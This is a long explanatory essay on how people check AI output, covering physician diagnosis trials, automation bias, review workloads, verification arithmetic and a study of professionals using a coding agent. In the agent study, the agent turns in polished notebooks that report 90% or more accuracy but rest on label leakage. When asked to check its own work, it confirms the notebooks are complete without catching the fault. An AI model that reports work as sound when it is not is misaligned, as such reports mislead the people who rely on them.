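Goh and colleagues deliberately gave the physicians no training in prompting, because hospitals were then introducing such tools with little or no training. More than a quarter of the physicians had used ChatGPT once or never. The researchers suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap, but physicians may equally have seen a good answer and preferred their own. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. A later trial with trained physicians is a better test of what instruction adds.

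The 92% is also easy to overinterpret. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the interval for the model's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The scoring rewarded complete lists of evidence, which language models produce readily. Clinicians had also already organized and summarized each patient's case, which is a large part of the job. In a 1975 outpatient study cited by Hua and colleagues, the referral letter and the conversation with the patient were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Because the model is now old, the result is best treated as historical, early evidence that access to a good model and knowledge of the field aren't enough to use the model well.

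### A dataset with a missing column

The two medical trials show little about how people worked with the tool minute by minute. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same task with the same agent while thinking aloud. Five were data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. The agent was GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

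The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on how employees spend their working time, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The data contained no record of who had left. Their written instructions included a warning about this gap and made dealing with it part of the task. Participants had 30 minutes, whereas job applicants had several days for the test and no AI.

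A program can learn to predict departures only from examples of people who left and people who stayed. Participants had no such examples, so they had to invent a stand-in or let the agent invent one. When the researchers gave the agent only the brief, it produced a polished notebook that reported accuracy of 90% or more but was worthless because of a fault known as *label leakage*.

### How label leakage works

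In machine learning, the *label* is the answer a model should learn to predict, and the *features* are the facts it predicts from. Leakage means that the features reveal the label. Suppose a company has six employees and records how many hours each one works in the evening and spends in meetings.

The agent needs a label, so it assumes that overworked people leave and marks everyone with more than ten evening hours as having left. It then trains a model to predict that mark from both columns, including evening hours. The model learns a cut-off at ten hours, which sorts everyone correctly.

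| Employee | Evening hours | Meeting hours | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 12 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 3 | 20 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| C | 12 | 8 | Left | Left | Left |
| D | 6 | 15 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| E | 11 | 22 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| F | 2 | 9 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The notebook shows 100% accuracy because all six predictions match the label the agent invented. Only three match what happened, which is worse than predicting that nobody would leave. The model has learned the agent's rule and nothing about why people resign.

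The usual safeguard, testing the model on people whose data was held back from training, doesn't help here. It exposes a model that has memorised its examples, but the labels for the held-back people came from the same rule, so the model passes easily.

Real cases are harder to spot than this one. An agent might combine several columns into a "risk score", add some random noise, derive the label from the score and then remove the score from the features. The model can still largely reconstruct the score from the columns that went into it, so Ma and colleagues gave no credit for this fix. They accepted notebooks that kept the label's ingredients out of the features, or that used data from earlier weeks to predict a label from later ones. Without real records, though, even these results are not evidence about real departures, and a good notebook would include that caveat.

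### What the participants produced and understood

Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model. Eleven of those 15 notebooks contained label leakage, and none of the 11 participants who wrote them noticed. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. Leakage affected four of the six experts who trained a model and seven of the nine novices, so expertise gave little protection. Only two participants spotted or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

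Experts understood their work better on average. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which kind of model they had built, what the label and features were, whether the data recorded who had left, and whether the model had a leakage problem. Experts scored 51% and novices 22%. Of the seven experts whom the researchers could score on the features question, four could explain which features their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

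But three of the eight experts scored zero. Experts with low scores had left almost everything to the agent. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years in the job, handed the task to three subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), didn't look at any of their intermediate work and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said, adding that this was how he usually worked. A lack of skill hardly explains his score. In this study, expertise made it possible for people to understand the work, but they still had to apply it, and the agent made it easy to skip that effort.

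Participants who understood more finished less of the task. The researchers scored completeness by whether a notebook contained the four things the brief required: a recommended method with reasons, working code, example results and a discussion of how to put the model into use. The seven people with the highest understanding scores produced notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. One designer sent the agent only two messages. In the first he gave it the entire brief, and in the second he asked whether the notebook met the requirements. His notebook was 100% complete, but his understanding score was zero. A data scientist with a perfect understanding score had completed an eighth of the task.

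A manager who saw only the notebooks would probably have preferred the designer's, and asking the participants how they felt about their work would not have corrected that impression. People who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), more engaged and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or sound.

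### Delegating and decomposing

Ma and colleagues sorted the sessions by how people worked. *Delegating* means handing the tool the decisions as well as the work. *Decomposing* means splitting the job into parts and making the important decisions in each part oneself. The table shows how participants began, with average scores for completeness and *validity*, which measures whether the notebook handled the missing data, label, model and testing soundly.

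| How they began | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the brief into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the job | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

The last column is weak evidence that decomposing gives sounder work, because it rests on only five people, four of them experts. The researchers also left out any validity item that didn't apply, so a notebook without a model couldn't lose marks for leakage. The people who decomposed built less and had fewer chances to go wrong. The difference in validity between people with high and low understanding (62% against 51%) was not statistically significant, and the gap between experts and novices (59% against 50%) wasn't clear either.

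Doing more oneself is more strongly linked to understanding more, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Part of this may be because people who already know the subject find it easier to get involved. Half an hour of asking an agent questions doesn't replace training in statistics. One novice designer spent the whole session asking sensible questions about method, but he built nothing and could not recall the specifics.

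People also misjudged how much they would delegate. Before the session, participants rated how large a part humans should play when agents help with their usual work, and the researchers later rated what each person did on the same scale. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said humans should be, and none was more involved. Some experts were less involved than their ratings and others were more involved. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first question was about their ordinary jobs and the task was unfamiliar to many of them. But novices most need to stay involved when the work is unfamiliar, even though they have the least to contribute then. The designer with the finished notebook said, "as I don't know ... I will let AI do it."

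These findings come from one company, one agent and one task, and participants had 30 minutes for work that normally takes days. They rated their own expertise, and the researchers present the results as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The time limit probably exaggerates the conflict between finishing the work and understanding it. With a full day, the careful experts might have completed their notebooks, and the delegators might have gone back and found the leakage.

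### Steering in practice

The sessions still show in some detail what people can do between writing the first prompt and accepting the result. Participants chose their own way of working, so none of these practices was tested in a randomised trial here, but one can see how each would have exposed the leakage.

A good place to split a job is at a decision that later work depends on. In the hiring task, these decisions were how to define the label and which features to use. A person who asks the agent for the label alone, and checks it before going on, has one rule to judge instead of a long notebook. One software engineer found that when the agent wrote a lot of code at once, she struggled to follow it, "not to mention fix its mistakes". A senior data scientist started with the simplest possible model so that he could follow it, and planned to give the agent more freedom once he did. His approach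 looks the most promising of those in the study for people who need to finish the work as well as understand it, because the agent still does most of the work once they understand the simple version.

Splitting a job into parts helps little if the user approves every part without judging it. The user has to know, or ask, what was assumed at each stage. In this task, it would have helped to write down, before any training began, how the label was made, which columns went into it, and which columns the model therefore could not use. Anyone who compares the two lists of columns can see the leakage, even without knowing much statistics. The user can ask the agent for the lists but has to compare them personally.

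Users can also pass their own assumptions to the model. When the patient in Hua and colleagues' test added "maybe food poisoning" to the symptoms, the first replies largely followed that guess. It is safer to first describe what happened, keep any guess separate, and ask the tool what other information it needs before it answers. If confidentiality rules allow it, pasting in a full record, such as a case file or a client's letter, avoids having to guess which details matter.

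Intermediate results deserve more attention than the final text because mistakes are still visible in them. A user could ask why each of a handful of employees was marked as a leaver, and count how many were marked in total. Ma and colleagues considered 5% to 20% a plausible share, so a label that marks half the company as leavers needs another look. Very high accuracy should also raise suspicion in a task like this, because people resign over things like a spouse's new job or a quarrel with a manager, which no record of meetings and emails could predict nine times out of ten.

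Participants rarely made this kind of check, even when the researchers took the agent away and asked them to criticise a plan and a notebook containing planted faults. Fourteen of the 20 noticed that the analysis had excluded people who never used a product, although it was meant to study who had adopted it. The results also showed almost no relationship between using the product and working habits, and nobody noticed that the written interpretation never said so. The first fault was visible in the text, but to find the second, a person had to compare the text with the numbers. Reading every line was not enough. One designer said she couldn't really pick out problems but would keep reading, and her notebook scored 38% for validity.

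Several participants asked the agent to check itself. Two of them, including the designer who sent two messages, ended up with complete notebooks containing leakage that neither they nor the agent had caught. The designer had asked whether the notebook included everything in the brief, and it did. Asking how the label was made, and whether any feature had gone into it, would at least have addressed the leakage, but even a specific question may not be enough. The researchers first had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, grade the notebooks using a marking scheme that described leakage in detail. When they checked its 160 scores by hand, they corrected 15, mostly because it had missed leakage.

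The people who steered the agent most closely made slower progress. All four participants who questioned the agent's method when they reviewed its work were experts, and their notebooks were 16% complete on average. A data scientist who has to defend a model to the board may gladly accept that pace, but few people could work that way on everything they give an agent in a week.

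## Deciding how much to check

Most people don't have time to follow every job as closely as the most careful data scientists did in the hiring task, so they have to choose which output to check and how closely. Some simple arithmetic, using illustrative amounts, helps with this.

### When a check is worth its cost

If a tool gets a share *e* of items wrong and the checker catches a share *s* of those errors, the residual error is *e*(1 − *s*). Laxer checking can cancel much of the gain from a better tool, as the memo example showed, or even all of it. With *e* at 10% and *s* at 80%, two errors remain in every 100 items, but with *e* at 4% and *s* at 40%, 2.4 remain. In this case, the better tool leaves fewer errors only if the checker catches more than half of its errors.

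A check also takes time. Call its cost *c*, and let *L* be the loss when an error goes out. On average the check prevents a loss of *e* × *s* × *L* per item, so it pays when

*e* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a tool gets 2% of insurance claims wrong, an error costs $5,000 and a check costs $20. An expert who catches 80% of errors prevents an average loss of $80 per claim, for a net saving of $60. A novice who catches 10% prevents only $10, so each of his checks loses $10. He would have to catch 20% to break even. Until he can, it is better to pass the claims to the expert, as long as the expert's check costs less than $80.

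To decide how much to check, a novice has to know how poor his catch rate is, and four in five people in the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues overrated their own judgment. A novice who believes he catches most errors will keep checking, and colleagues who hear that he has checked the claims may look less closely. A firm can measure catch rates by planting errors in finished work and counting how many a checker finds. It can also ask two people to check the same documents separately. If Ana finds 12 of the 15 errors that Ben found, her catch rate is probably around 80%, though this method overestimates her rate if some errors are hard for both of them to see.

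The same formula helps to decide how thorough a check should be. Suppose a second, slower check of each claim costs $60 and raises the expert's catch rate from 80% to 95%. It prevents another $15 of loss per claim, so it isn't worth doing. If an error cost $50,000, the second check would prevent $150 of loss per claim and would be worth its cost.

The formula leaves out the time to fix an error and the harm done when a checker "corrects" something that was right. It also treats the person who does the checking as the one who bears the loss. When the loss falls on a client instead, *L* is small for the employee, and she may stop checking long before the client would want her to.

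### What people say they do

Most of the evidence on how much people check comes from surveys. The largest, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people, including workers in a wide range of industries. Companies with a commercial interest in the subject paid for several of the others. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports on a British poll for a training company, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports on an American one for a company that offers an AI tool for writing CVs. Sonar, which makes code-checking software, surveyed developers.

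| Survey | Who answered | What they said about checking | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Workers in 47 countries | 66% had relied on output without evaluating it; 42% did so at least sometimes | KPMG, a consultancy, and the University of Melbourne |
| TechRadar | 2,000 British workers | 24% verify an answer before going ahead | O'Reilly, the training company |
| CPA Practice Advisor | 1,012 American workers | 40% review output every time, 25% most of the time | Resume Now, the CV company |
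| Sonar | Over 1,100 developers | 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it | Sonar |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Someone who checks nine drafts in ten would count among both the 66% who have relied on output without evaluating it and the American workers who review it most of the time. Who answered the American question is also unclear. In that survey, 59% of workers said they had not yet used AI for work, but the answers about checking add up to 100%. Either only the 400 or so people who had used AI for work were asked, or many people who hadn't used it answered anyway.

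Each survey found a problem that fits its sponsor's interests. O'Reilly sells training, and its poll found that workers check too little, that 35% had received no training or guidance on AI in the past year, and that only 16% had received training related to their role. UnlikelyAI, an AI company, paid for a survey of 1,000 British decision-makers that found the opposite problem. According to Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*, employees spend almost as long checking AI's work as using it. In a survey sponsored by Glean, another AI company, workers reported that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but the Miami Herald reports that they spent more than six hours checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. These findings could all be true, since people may spend hours checking some outputs and no time on others, but a reader who saw only one survey would get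 its sponsor's view of the problem.

A King's College London survey of students in April 2026 found a similar gap between knowing about errors and checking for them. The vast majority had found problems in AI output, but fewer than half said they regularly checked it (Times Higher Education, *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*, 2026).

Self-reports have limits that a bigger sample doesn't remove. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous, but they still think people may have understated their carelessness. "Checking" can mean opening every source or glancing at the first page, and no survey of this kind measures how many errors people catch. In their survey, 56% of workers said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but workers could report only the mistakes they knew about. A worker who never checks could honestly report none. To find out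 how many errors people miss, researchers have to put known errors in front of them, as they have done in trials with physicians.

The surveys are more useful on why people skip checks. Among Sonar's developers, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but half of them didn't always check it. Teaching them that the tool makes mistakes would tell them nothing new. The work involved may be a better explanation, because 38% said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's. Some of the unchecked code may also have been trivial enough that skipping the check was sensible. In the American survey, 17% reviewed output only when something seemed off. That habit works with a sloppy colleague but badly with a tool whose wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

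In the Melbourne survey, workers who had received training or education in AI were more likely to engage critically with its output most of the time (53% against 40%). They were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), which includes hiding AI use and uploading company data as well as skipping checks. This difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI. They suggest that trained people may trust the tools more, or feel entitled to set their own rules. Trained people may also be better at recognising their own use as careless. Both differences are small next to the variation between individuals, and the survey can't show whether training caused either of them.

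When someone doesn't check AI-written work, a colleague often has to. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* describes a survey of 1,150 workers by Stanford researchers and a consulting firm about AI-written work that looks finished but lacks substance. Recipients have to work out what is wrong with it, and they thought less of the colleagues who sent it. In a British survey for Arden University, 2,000 workers reported spending an average of nearly seven hours a week correcting or redoing colleagues' AI-assisted work, according to HeadTopics' *UK Workers Spend Seven Hours Weekly Correcting AI Errors*. That is close to a fifth of a full-time week, which seems too high for a typical worker, and the university may benefit from a high figure because it sells courses. Still, the sender saves time by skipping the check even if a colleague loses more time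 fixing the work, so the sender might not check even when the firm as a whole would benefit. Only 13% of the workers in the Arden survey felt confident that they could identify fake sources, so many recipients may not find the errors either.

### Polished output gets fewer questions

Records of what people type avoid some of the problems of self-report. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's own model, from one week in January 2026. The researchers started with a list of 24 habits of good AI use. They used another model to check each conversation for the 11 habits that can be seen in a conversation.

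About one conversation in eight produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users gave more direction but questioned the result less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

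One explanation is that people treat an artifact as finished because it looks finished. Anthropic also offers two more innocent explanations: facts may matter less in an artifact such as a web page design, or people may check the artifact elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. We can't tell from the conversations which explanation is right. The drops are only a few points, and the sample leaves out short exchanges, in which people may check even less.

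Users refined the work over several exchanges in 86% of conversations. In those conversations, they were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning and four times as likely to notice missing context as in the rest. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation for this reason, but the comparison doesn't show that longer conversations make people more critical. Users who spot a problem have a reason to keep talking, and longer conversations give all users more chances to ask questions.

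### More output than reviewers can read

When novices follow the arithmetic and pass their work to an expert, she ends up with more than she can read. Software companies can measure this because most of them record who reviewed what. A programmer proposes a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on or approve before the change becomes part of the product.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company's total grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers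 grew only 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer went on writing comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without a word. (A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the share of careful reviews may have fallen less than these figures suggest.)

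People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total number grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. A rough calculation from the shares above suggests that the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 100.

The wait for a careful review also got longer. Among pull requests that received a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped substantive review, including some that were approved automatically.

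The effect of the lost reviews is harder to measure. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a common sign of a mistake, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or developers may have given the tools safer work. Neither measure includes errors that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. Even when the share of faulty changes falls, customers can encounter more faults if the total number of changes grows. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by about 40%, while pull requests rose by about 80%.

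This was one company, with unlimited spending on AI tools and a boss who had publicly set a target. Merged pull requests per engineer rose as planned, but that metric didn't measure the change in reviewing. He and his colleagues advise companies to pair any output target with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and suggest keeping track of the code that people no longer look at.

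*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. This gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. For the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in common use, so agents don't explain all of the difference.

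Some reviewers now use AI to decide what to review. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved their attention, and 13% to choose between pull requests. This could help reviewers use limited time well, but a model that ranks changes by risk also makes errors, and a reviewer may never open a change it wrongly ranks as safe. Someone should occasionally read a few of the changes ranked least risky.

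### Matching the check to the job

People with limited time can follow an instruction to check everything only by checking everything lightly. Suppose an accountant has 100 minutes to check ten documents. One is a letter to a client in which an error would cost $50,000, and the other nine are internal notes in which an error would cost $100 each. Each document has a 5% chance of containing an error. If she spends ten minutes on each and catches 40% of errors, she prevents an expected loss of about $1,020. If she spends 55 minutes on the letter and catches 90%, and five minutes on each note and catches 20%, she prevents about $2,260 in the same time. These figures are invented, but favoring the important item prevents more loss whenever the stakes differ this much and extra time on that item still finds more errors.

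TechRadar's *What happens when AI is confidently wrong in the workplace?* makes the same argument in an opinion piece by an executive at MetaCompliance, which sells security training. He considers "check everything" unrealistic and recommends light spot checks for work such as internal drafts, and strict approval for anything that affects jobs, money or customers. The principle is sound, but spot checks catch fewer errors than people may expect. If 10 of 100 documents contain an error and someone with an 80% catch rate checks 20 of them at random, she will find one or two errors on average, and more than eight will remain. The main benefit is information about the other documents. She has about a four in five chance of finding at least one error, and if she does, she should check the rest. If only two of the 100 documents contain errors, that chance falls to about three in ten, so finding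 none is weak evidence that the batch has none.

The stakes depend partly on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A clumsy paragraph in a shared draft does little harm because a colleague can change it later, but nobody can unsend a confidential email, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment. Where possible, it is better to check just before the step that can't be undone and let the tool work more freely until then. Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it in time. A company can easily correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but if it has already used that figure to set prices for a year, the correction won't change what customers were charged.

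Errors also matter more when they are repeated. When a tool applies one misunderstood rule to 500 invoices, small errors can add up to a large total. Checking the rule itself and a handful of unusual invoices takes a few minutes and can prevent more harm than carefully reading fifty ordinary ones.

How easy the output is to verify affects both how long a check takes and what share of errors it catches. A spreadsheet can recalculate a total in a second and will find almost every error in the addition, so that check is worth doing even when little is at stake. For work that is hard to verify, such as a forecast, reading the tool's answer more slowly may not help much, and it makes more sense for a person to work out a separate answer and compare the two. If that takes as long as doing the job by hand, the tool has saved no time, though the second answer may still be useful.

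The table applies these considerations to four kinds of office work. Its suggestions follow from the reasoning above, and no trial has tested them as a set.

| Output | If an error goes out | How hard it is to verify | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a team meeting | Little harm, and colleagues can object | Easy | Read it once |
| Figures in a monthly report | Some harm, and a correction is possible | Easy | Recalculate every total and trace a sample of figures to the records |
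| Payments, or a list of files to delete | Serious harm that may be permanent | Easy | Check every item before anything happens |
| Advice on an unusual tax question | Serious harm that may take years to appear | Hard | Ask a specialist to reach an answer separately, or don't use the tool |

A single document can contain several of these kinds of output. A consultant's report may have forty claims, of which three support the recommendation and the rest are background. The consultant can trace the three to their sources, redo the calculation that connects them, and read the background at normal speed. This takes domain expertise, since someone who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell which three claims matter.

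## Finding errors in the output: trials with professionals

Researchers have measured catch rates with planted errors mostly among doctors, who know their subject well and whose answers other doctors can mark.

In one simulation, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained a factual error or left out something that could harm the patient. For each of those four, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the error properly, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). So 25% to 35% of the physicians dealt with each error properly, even though they were working in their own field.

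The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. They edited roughly another 20% to 40% but left the error in. Rewording a reply can feel like checking it. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. These rates come from 20 people and four errors, so they could easily differ elsewhere, but they would have to be much lower to be reassuring.

### Physicians with training in AI

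These physicians may not have known how such tools fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI*, reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians in this trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

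In the trial registered as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, and could also consult their usual reference works. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the registration, a trained doctor should have been able to identify these errors. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

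Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice.

These averages understate the damage each error did, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, its preferred diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a drop of nearly 29 points. Physicians who saw the errors may have done even worse. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the tool, so some of the rest may never have seen the errors. If those people did as well as the group with correct advice,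 the physicians who read the errors got about half of the flawed cases right.

The 14-point drop is the difference between physicians given correct advice and physicians given flawed advice. Both groups had the tool, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done alone. In the talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) described the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no such group. The American physicians whom Goh and colleagues tested without GPT-4 had a median score of 74% on a similar kind of marking scheme. Their cases were different, so the comparison can't show whether the Pakistani physicians' 73.3% with flawed advice was lower than, equal to or higher than what they would have scored alone.

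Both groups had also taken the 20-hour course. The AI's errors still affected these physicians, but untrained physicians might have done much worse or no worse. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigns the training.

### Is it bias, or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that the trial's result is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors also do worse when a laboratory sends them a wrong result or a colleague gives them a wrong opinion. On this view, the trial shows only that bad advice makes doctors less accurate, which was already accepted, and its data don't support attributing their errors to bias.

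Some arithmetic shows that they have a point. Suppose a physician gets 75% of difficult cases right alone, the tool gets 90% right in her experience, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the tool three times out of four (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075), so without other evidence she should defer to it when they disagree. Now suppose a researcher secretly makes the tool wrong half the time. The odds reverse (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, against 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375), and she should trust herself, but she hasn't been told. She will lose accuracy even if she weighs the advice perfectly given what she knows. Calling this automation bias requires knowing how much weight the advice deserved, which the trial didn't establish.

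There is also some evidence that suggestions have this effect in general. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggested diagnosis than to reject an incorrect one. The order of the suggestions made no difference, whereas if people were gradually learning to trust the source, a run of correct suggestions should have made them more likely to accept the next.

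One weakness in the objection is that these physicians had the whole case in front of them, whereas a doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result often can't tell that it's wrong. A physician who worked through the case before reading the advice had a fair chance of noticing that the advice didn't fit. So the trial does measure a failure to catch errors, whatever the cause is called.

A direct test would give two groups the same wrong advice and tell one group that it came from a colleague. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* reports a broader proposal by Rodman and Zwaan that researchers ask whether a doctor with a tool reasons better than a doctor alone. The Pakistani trial couldn't settle that question either.

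### Physicians who could see the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians in all, that tested whether physicians stop following wrong advice once they see evidence against it. They should stop if they follow it only because they have no reason to doubt it.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

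At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

| | Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
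| Drug that works | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug that does nothing | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels affected how often physicians gave the drug, and so how many recoveries they saw. In the first experiment, an average physician gave it to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 recover, and gave it to about 17 "less sensitive" patients and saw 12 recover. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but 19 recoveries leave a stronger impression than 12. Physicians who had treated more of the "less sensitive" patients gave higher ratings for that group, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

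The physicians deserve some sympathy. With 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the observed recovery rates will differ by 14 points or more about one time in three by chance, even if the true rates are equal. Nobody could have proved in one session that the labels were false, and someone who began by trusting them had no overwhelming reason to stop.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. On average, they left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and those patients recovered as often as the treated ones. Since 70% recovered without the drug, even a perfect drug could have raised the recovery rate by only 30 percentage points. To see this, physicians had to track what happened to the untreated patients, and apparently few did.

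These results partly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels that they did not explicitly attribute to AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who liked AI more, or who thought this system more reliable, were not detectably more influenced by it. So the error doesn't seem to require special trust in AI. But the experiments also show that people can keep making the error despite contrary evidence, which one would not expect if they had merely been given a wrong fact.

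Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. They did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI system. The invented disease matters most for interpreting the result, because the physicians could not use what they knew about real diseases and drugs. They had to reason from data, and a medical degree helped little with that. The researchers suggest that doctors with training in clinical research might do better.

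### Errors of commission and omission

Long before language models, researchers studied pilots and other people who work with automated aids. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier distinguished two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation although other information contradicts it, as when a pharmacist dispenses the wrong dose because a tool suggested it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a lawyer misses a filing deadline because the tool's summary of the case left it out.

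Errors of commission and omission require different kinds of checking. For an error of commission, the checker can compare what the tool wrote with the evidence. Nothing in the output marks an omission, so the checker has to know what a complete answer would contain or search the source material for what is missing, which is work the tool was supposed to save.

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on the use of language models in infectious disease, quotes Skitka and her colleagues' view that automated cues reduce the effort people put into looking for other information and thinking it through. A later study of mammography readers observed something like this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers spotted fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers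 were less likely to fix their gaze on the cancer in those images, and looked at it for less time when they did. Some of the harm therefore came from how readers searched the images, before they weighed any evidence.

The American health agency AHRQ describes a related problem, *automation complacency*, or poor monitoring of a system, especially one that rarely fails. It adds that people over-rely on automation more when they are busy or hurried. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research, concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Inattention would explain this, since an expert can't apply her knowledge to something she doesn't look at.

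When the evidence is quick to read, professionals can do better than the laboratory results suggest. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and presumably overruled it in the rest. Even so, one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

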